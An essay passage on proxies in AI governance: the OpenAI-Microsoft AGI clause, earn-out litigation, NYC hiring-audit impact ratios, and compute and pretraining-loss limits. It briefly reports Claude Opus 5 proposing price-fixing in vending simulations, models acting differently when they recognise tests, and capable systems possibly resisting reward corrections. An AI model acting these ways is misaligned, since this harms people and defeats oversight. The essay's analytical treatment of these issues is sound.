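The 2025 version relied on a panel's declaration that a system was AGI rather than on proof, which nobody could provide. A court can easily establish whether the panel has made that declaration, even though it may have no idea whether the system is AGI. This leaves the panel with the difficult decision about whether a system is AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* points out that the companies published neither the panel's members nor its criteria. It also quotes OpenAI's view, from earlier in 2025, that the first AGI will be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". The panel would have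 had to pick that point, with billions of dollars depending on the choice.

A date can be checked without judgement, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone has built AGI. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, it will still owe Microsoft a share of its revenue for that year unless it has reached the cap. The clause was originally meant to keep the most powerful systems out of an investor's exclusive control, and the companies found no way to measure that.

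### What each company stood to gain

OpenAI had a reason to want a loose definition of AGI. If its revenue were $50 billion a year and Microsoft's share were 20 per cent, achieving AGI a year earlier would save it $10 billion. Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have given it another reason. According to Reuters, The Information reported that part of that investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI.

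Microsoft wanted a strict definition for the same reason. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI early because of one impressive model, and calls the panel a win for Microsoft. The profit threshold would have protected Microsoft even better. OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft's rights looked safe for years, however capable OpenAI's models became.

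With fixed dates, Microsoft no longer has to worry about an early declaration of AGI, and OpenAI knows that its payments will end even if it never builds AGI. OpenAI can explain this to potential investors.

### Expert determination and good faith

Commercial lawyers often deal with conditions that a court would find hard to judge. One way to handle them is expert determination, in which the parties agree to let a specialist decide a particular question. When a company is sold, for example, an accountant may decide what its stock was worth on the day of the sale. Courts normally treat the answer as final unless the expert was dishonest or answered the wrong question. An expert has a narrower task than an arbitrator, who can decide a whole legal dispute.

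Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention that a third party will know more than the people who wrote the contract, which is a good reason to leave such decisions to one. An expert in 2030 should understand advanced AI better than a lawyer did in 2019. But an accountant valuing stock works from established standards and usually gets written instructions from both sides. The published terms for the AGI panel included no such standards or instructions.

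Judges can also rely on a duty of good faith. Delaware law, which governs the incorporation of many large American companies, adds this duty to every contract. Holmes, Halper and Crough (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, describe two uses for it. A court can require a party to use its discretion honestly, and can fill a gap when something happens that the parties could not have foreseen. If Delaware law had applied to the 2019 contract, Microsoft could have relied on the first use to challenge a declaration that OpenAI made only to escape its obligations. Microsoft would have had to prove bad faith, which is difficult when the definition is so vague that an honest person might agree with the declaration.

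### An earn-out for surgical robots

Companies face a similar problem when a buyer and a seller disagree about what an unproven product is worth. They often agree on an earn-out, under which the buyer pays part of the price later if the business meets certain milestones. Reuters recommends clear triggers for such deals, such as US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval of a drug, which it says leaves nothing to debate. Even with a clear trigger, a dispute over surgical robots led to years of litigation.

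In 2019 the health care company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, which was developing two surgical robots. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more for meeting ten milestones. Two were sales targets, and the other eight required a type of FDA clearance called 510(k), which a manufacturer gets by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The first milestone for the iPlatform robot was worth $400 million if the FDA cleared the robot by the end of 2021 for one operation on the upper abdomen and one on the lower.

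J&J could avoid these payments by neglecting the robots, so Auris asked for protection. The contract required J&J to put as much effort into the robots as it usually put into its own "priority medical device products", and barred it from acting with the intention of avoiding a payment.

According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), J&J entered iPlatform in a contest against Verb, a robot of its own, within days of completing the purchase. More than 80 Auris staff had to leave their normal work to prepare. iPlatform won, and J&J then decided to merge the two projects, although it expected this to cause a year's delay. When J&J's chief executive asked about the combined robot's low valuation, the chief financial officer replied that it looked better once he considered what would happen to the "contingent payment".

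In August 2019 the FDA announced that new robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route for their first clearance and would instead need De Novo review, which is meant for devices with no close predecessor. J&J told staff that the milestones were cancelled. By the end of 2021 it had shelved the robot, and it paid none of the $2.35 billion.

Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders and in 2024 won more than $1 billion. The trial judge thought good faith required J&J to seek De Novo clearance and to treat it as equivalent to the clearance named in the contract. On January 12, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision. The FDA had announced before the sale that it might change the rules, so the parties could have foreseen the problem and written a clause for it. J&J would have owed nothing for the first milestone even if the FDA had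 granted the robot De Novo clearance on time and for the right operations, because the contract named a different clearance.

The court upheld the rest. Once iPlatform had De Novo clearance, it could have served as its own predecessor and reopened the 510(k) route for the later milestones, so J&J still had to work towards them. The contract also gave the court a comparison for J&J's business decisions, which judges usually lack. Both sides understood that J&J's only "priority" device was Velys, a robot for orthopaedic surgery. J&J had started Velys with a simple version and paid its team bonuses for quick clearance. With iPlatform, it insisted on starting with a complex stomach operation and withdrew most of the bonuses.

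The court also upheld a finding of fraud over a $100 million milestone for Auris's other robot. J&J's chief executive had presented the payment as almost certain without mentioning that a patient had died in a related study. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, attribute about $300 million of the original award to the first milestone. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Fortis's law firm, Selendy Gay (2026).

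A good-faith claim may be more useful against a buyer who manipulates the number itself. Potter Anderson's *Recent Earnout Decisions by Delaware Courts Provide Implied Covenant Lessons* describes two other cases in which sellers accused buyers of holding down revenue, or failing to collect customers' payments, to avoid an earn-out. Both judges let the good-faith claims go ahead.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

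Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts with unavoidable gaps, and add that leaving a gap can be sensible. People who expect to know more later can plan to renegotiate or to let a third party decide. Similarly, an AI developer can plan to revise the reward function or to have somebody else fill in what it leaves out.

The AGI clause fits this part of the argument. Two rich companies with a lot of money at stake could not write a lasting definition, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. They tried both remedies, bringing in a third party and renegotiating. The paper also observes that an old contract affects the bargaining over a new one. OpenAI's right to declare AGI probably affected its bargaining with Microsoft, since Nolan describes that right as a possible source of leverage.

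The evidence is weaker for the claim that courts and custom fill such gaps, as they do for the worker who walks around the vase. In the Auris case, the court enforced the terms the parties had written and refused to add the one they had left out. Custom could not have helped OpenAI and Microsoft much either, because people don't use the term AGI consistently.

A contract can stay vague for years because nobody has to apply a clause until a dispute arises. OpenAI and Microsoft did business under the 2019 definition without having to decide whether a system met it. A reward function, however, has to score every attempt from the start of training, so its designer must choose a proxy straight away.

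Much of the trouble with the AGI clause came from the companies' opposing interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that a machine does not bargain over its reward and in principle has no goal except the one its designer gives it, but they argue that a conflict appears as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. This is true, but a developer can usually correct the reward without asking the model, whereas Microsoft had to agree to every change in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that very capable systems might resist such corrections, which would make setting a reward more like negotiating a contract.

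Enforcement is different too. J&J's bill came more than five years after Fortis sued, and the fear of a similar one may make other buyers more careful. A model has no money to lose, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose giving AI something like a sense of guilt, by penalising it for any action it predicts people would judge wrong. Predicting disapproval accurately would not be enough. In Andon Labs' vending-machine games, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might be illegal and later proposed it anyway. The designer would still have to make the penalty large enough to outweigh the gain in the bank balance.

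## The impact ratio in audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. The law has the opposite problem to the AGI clause, because it defines its measure exactly but attaches no consequence to a bad result. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023.

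### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify applicants, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. A program that decides who gets an interview can fall under the law even if people make the final choice. The law does not cover a program that searches for people to invite to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

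An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### How an auditor calculates the ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software selects. The ratio is then

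impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and the men's is 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of sex with these categories.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one that publishes a ratio of 1, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

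When software scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large difference between groups among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

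An employer can also rely on an audit that combines data from several companies, as long as the employer contributed its own data or has never used the software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's example of such an audit obscures differences between jobs and even between employers. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. The impact ratio is 0.6 for each job but 1 when the two jobs are combined.

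### Small groups and chance

A single decision can greatly change a small group's ratio. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) gives an example in which the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, the group with the highest rate. The women's ratio is 0.79. It would be 0.90 if the software selected one more woman and 0.68 if it selected one fewer.

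The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these 17 women do. In *Null Compliance*, an early study of the law, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) found that published audits omitted 20 per cent of their ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

The ratio alone does not show whether a difference between two rates could easily be due to chance. The last column of this table gives the result of a chi-squared test, a standard way to check this.

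| Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio | Probability of a gap this large if the software favours neither sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | About 34% |
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | About 3% |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,400 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Less than one in a million |

The third employer has the best ratio and the strongest evidence of a real difference.

### From enforcement guideline to fairness software

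The impact ratio comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can unintentionally break the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by using a test that screens out Black applicants and has no proper connection with the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Federal agencies then needed a simple way to spot employers who might be breaking the law.

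In 1978, federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which they would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. California had used the same fraction a few years earlier. A ratio of 0.75 for women would fall below this line. The guidelines allowed exceptions, such as for differences based on small numbers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

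In 2015 Michael Feldman and other computer scientists turned the guideline into a definition that a program could apply to any set of decisions. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that this version was no longer limited to employment and that it compared each group with the majority instead of with the most successful group. They surveyed seven software packages for measuring fairness and found that six suggested an 80 per cent threshold, including one for mortgage lending. Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception, and one data scientist who found no threshold there took the 80 per cent from IBM's package.

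The ratio suits programmers because it needs only a list of decisions and each person's group. The same few lines of code work for decisions about jobs, loans and bail, and the result can be compared with a pass mark that looks official. Checking whether hiring software picks good workers would take months of performance records, and an employer has no such records for the people it rejected.

### Discrimination and job performance

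Watkins and colleagues object that courts do not decide cases by the four-fifths rule. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused a significant difference between groups, and judges give more weight to statistical tests than to the ratio. The employer can reply that the practice serves a real business need, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have served it. A strength test for firefighters might therefore be lawful with a ratio of 0.5, while a test unrelated to the job might be unlawful even with a ratio of 0.9.

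The ratio also does not measure how well anyone would do the work. Software that tossed a coin for each applicant would get a ratio close to 1 in any large sample. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the main question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An auditor can meet every requirement of Local Law 144 without considering that question.

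The impact ratio depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If software accepts 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women, the women's acceptance ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity, but the software rejects women five times as often as men.

A developer who treats an impact ratio of 0.8 as a target can reach it without making the software better at judging applicants. Several of the packages that Watkins and colleagues surveyed include a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data to bring the ratio closer to 1.

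### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has largely abandoned disparate impact as a basis for enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions based on race. The office would limit liability to practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", according to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department rescinded its own rule the next month.

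On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted two to one to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule (TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026)). The same day, it dropped a requirement that tens of thousands of companies report their staff's demographics (Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026)).

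Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because that right comes from the Civil Rights Act, not the guidelines. The guidelines never bound the courts. EEOC (2026) explains that under the Act's employment provisions, the agency can make binding rules only about procedure, records and reporting. The agency's decision also leaves other federal agencies free to interpret the guidelines themselves, according to the National Law Review.

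New York City wrote the impact ratio into its own rules, so auditors must keep calculating it. But those rules take their race and sex categories from the federal report that the EEOC has just dropped, so the city may need to write its own list. *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the EEOC's July proposal to drop the report would also end related record-keeping duties. If employers keep fewer records, auditors will have less data.

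### What employers have published

In late 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about jobs such as warehouse work.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
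| With New York City jobs on offer | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were below 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with poor results also had a reason not to publish them. Auditors told another group of researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer had removed its audit from the web before the students began their search, and an archived copy contained ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

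*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection, with less favourable results. Of the 116 audits it found published by November 2024, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference arises because the earlier study's figure of 2.3 per cent is a share of individual ratios, not of audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, and if each independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being low, about 42 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

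Many of these audits are also poor evidence. In 83 per cent, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Adding 20 women who did not state their sex to the example with 100 men and 100 women would make the women's true ratio 0.63 if the software rejected them all and 0.90 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the published ratios could fall below 0.8 if every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question. They consider that assumption unrealistic. The figure was 28 per cent when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

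The rules allow an employer with too little real data to use test data, for which the city sets no standards. One auditor generated random scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores favour no group except by chance, whatever the real software does.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring software never reached the department responsible.

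Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. They also report that all 32 companies had published audits, so none of the 17 problems was a failure to publish a required audit.

The city denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also declined to study why it receives so few complaints. One likely reason is that applicants cannot complain about software they have not been told about.

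### How employers decide that the law does not apply

Under the city's rules, software substantially assists or replaces human judgement if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose an employer gives 40 per cent of the weight to a software score, 40 per cent to a recruiter's opinion and 20 per cent to experience. The law does not apply, because the score does not outweigh the recruiter's opinion. If the employer changes the first two weights to 41 and 39 per cent, the law applies, although nearly all the same people will get interviews. Most employers probably never write down such weights, which gives them even more freedom to decide whether the law applies to them.

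Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. People inside a company may be able to see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, but applicants and researchers cannot verify it. Wright and colleagues therefore call a missing audit "null compliance", since it could mean that the employer has no such software, has decided that the law does not cover it, or is breaking the law.

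Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are not covered. Fines for a single violation that lasted all year would total at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win a much larger lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. An outsider could check what the software does much more easily than how the employer uses it. They also recommend that employers send every audit to a public collection.

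The law may have changed behaviour in ways that the number of audits doesn't show. One company told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but avoided it for jobs in New York City. Nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so it is not known whether this helped the company's applicants.

### Audits of AI developers in Illinois

Illinois requires a different kind of audit for large developers of the most capable AI models. The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and requires independent audits every year from 2028. Laws of this kind usually identify developers by their revenue and the computing power they use for training, which leaves less room for a company to decide that it is exempt.

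The audit compares a company's conduct with its published safety framework, which describes how the company will test for severe risks and respond to them. Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, add safeguards if the model scores above a certain level, and get a named executive's approval before release. An auditor can inspect the test results, check that the safeguards were working, and compare the approval date with the release date. If the records are accurate and complete, the auditor can attest that the company did what it promised.

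The auditor cannot conclude from this that the model is safe. The test may leave out the most dangerous kind of help, or the company may have set the level too high. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as models often did in the vending-machine simulations. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Publishing the framework offers some protection, because outsiders can criticise a weak promise.

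Auditors in Illinois will need agreed methods, which auditors of hiring software have lacked. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), the auditor gives an opinion on the company's own statements about its bias testing and says that the field has no generally accepted standards.

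*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) develops a proposal to fix audit criteria in advance, as accountants do, and uses Local Law 144 as an example. Common criteria would stop a developer from choosing its own pass mark, but people would first have to agree on what counts as adequate safety.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for AI developers. They range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The highest level would give much better evidence that the company's claims are true, but it requires access to confidential models and records, which creates security risks. Another option is to require a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. An auditor could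 then test the argument, though the result would still be a judgement about risk.

The reliability of an audit also depends on who pays the auditor. New York bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the software company, but the client can still choose and pay the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative with factories in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their pollution measurements. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Repeating a measurement can expose a false pollution reading, but repeating a safety test on an AI model would not reveal a danger that the test was never designed to find.

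## Training compute and pretraining loss as limits on AI capability

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful AI models need a number to identify them by, preferably before anyone has used them. The European Union and several American states use training compute, the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

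An AI agent that runs a shop tries to increase its bank balance, whereas a developer facing a limit on compute or loss wants to stay within the limit while its models become more capable. The French householders who built with fewer windows similarly lowered their tax without having to live in smaller houses.

A developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on extra duties and carries on, whereas OpenAI's proposed limit would require developers to stop when they reached it until they could monitor their models better.

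### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

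American state laws, beginning with California's SB 53, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure. In California the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to companies that have trained or begun to train such a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

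In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI makes the practical case for compute. A developer decides roughly how much compute to use before training begins, an auditor can check the amount afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. A benchmark score is available only after training and may reflect faulty questions.

Compute was also a fair guide to capability when the EU drafted its law. Developers then spent 90 to 99 per cent of their training compute on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. More pretraining reliably produced a more capable model.

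### How to count the operations

A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction and about four while the training program works out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

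6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model is above the European threshold and below the American one. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count towards training compute.

The other method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They pass the European threshold after two weeks and reach 6 × 10²⁵ operations after 87 days. If training continued, they would pass the American threshold after 145 days in total.

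An outside auditor can check the hardware figures against chip invoices, cloud bills, electricity meters and job logs. If the developer reports 87 days of training but the meters show 200 days at full load, the developer has to explain what the chips did for the other 113 days. The auditor needs the logs as well as the meters, because the meters cannot show whether the chips were training another model or answering customers' questions.

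### How capability came loose from compute

Developers now get much of a model's ability from post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o using less than 10 per cent more compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a benchmark of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI judges that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A regulator who adds up training operations counts those from pretraining and post-training equally.

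Some of the computation behind a model's capability also takes place in other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. If a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a teacher and 2 × 10²⁵ to train its student, a regulator who counts only the student's own training will place the student far below the American threshold.

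Rules differ on what else belongs in the total. The EU includes the compute used to generate artificial training text, but Biden's order did not. According to Epoch AI, both left out the compute used to build reward models. Neither can account for tools that a company gives a model after training, such as web search or a coding environment.

Better methods also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that count includes later training, as California's definition requires, those models are not "frontier models" under the state's law. They are far more capable than anything on sale in 2023, when an American rule first used the 10²⁶ figure. The law's duties for companies would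 still apply to Anthropic if it had begun to train even one model above that figure.

Epoch AI concludes that compute can still help regulators choose which models to examine, even though it predicts capability poorly. Some mistakes are tolerable in this use, since flagging a harmless model only means some unnecessary testing for the developer. Missing a dangerous model is worse, which is a reason to set the compute threshold low and let regulators add models individually, as the EU does.

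### Loss and perplexity

A limit on loss avoids some of these problems because it applies to the model that pretraining produces, however few operations that took. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, here −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39.

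The loss for a whole text of N tokens is the average,

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. For this reason people also call the loss "log-perplexity".

| Probability of each correct token | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 every time | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 every time | 0.69 | 2.00 |
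| 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 | 1.03 | 2.81 |
| 1.00 every time | 0 | 1.00 |

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. The third row has the same average probability as the second, 0.50, but a much higher loss, because the logarithm makes the loss large when the model assigns a very low probability to the correct token.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model (the model before any post-training) predicts text that the developer kept out of its training data. A lower loss means better prediction, so a ceiling on capability sets a minimum loss.

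### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge amount of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because a computer can store a text in less space when it can guess most of what comes next. He therefore treats pretraining loss as a general measure of progress. He published OpenAI's own figures on November 22, 2026, and acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood.

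OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code. The loss figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

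These small differences compound over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a reduction in loss of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, so a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the correct passage about e¹⁵, or 3.3 million, times the probability that GPT-4 does.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects today's methods of checking models to get worse as the loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

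*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki names no value for the first limit. OpenAI staff told critics that the idea was not yet a specific proposal. Pachocki also admits that he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an objection from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If he is right, developers cannot derive a safe limit from the curve and can only choose a point at which to pause training and examine the model.

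### What the acceleration in 2026 might mean

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the research organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after the trend changed in February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate. At the later rate it would take less than five months, so companies would have very little time to agree on a limit.

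The later rate depends on a few models released within months of each other. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR afterwards put the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Some of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape was an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

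gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no lasting change of pace. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research reached its models almost at once. Mowshowitz's reading of the curve fits this, since he finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later.

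Anthropic's loss, which the company published in December, gives some further support because it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, so it had less catching up to do. Catching up cannot easily explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all. If it was the main cause at OpenAI, OpenAI's loss should soon begin to fall more slowly again.

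Another puzzle is that capability did not jump when pretraining loss improved. Two indexes that combine many benchmarks, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in trend in early 2026. In a note on December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so a model that reasons effectively over thousands of tokens can score highly with an ordinary base model. They hypothesise that OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from better reasoning and its recent progress from better base models, which would leave the indexes rising steadily.

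### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises the release of OpenAI's data and calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human oversight, and he thinks loss alone is a poor safeguard against it.

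He compared several models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. If developers had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

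According to oaoage, Kaplan draws three objections to a limit on loss:

- It misses the gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can move the number by changing how they train a model or how they format the test.
- It would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than pretraining.

The figures support the first objection well. The index is Anthropic's own, but METR's comparison with two other indexes also showed capability and loss moving separately. Raschka does not discuss limits, but his description of training explains this: pretraining gives a model its knowledge, and post-training lets the model use it.

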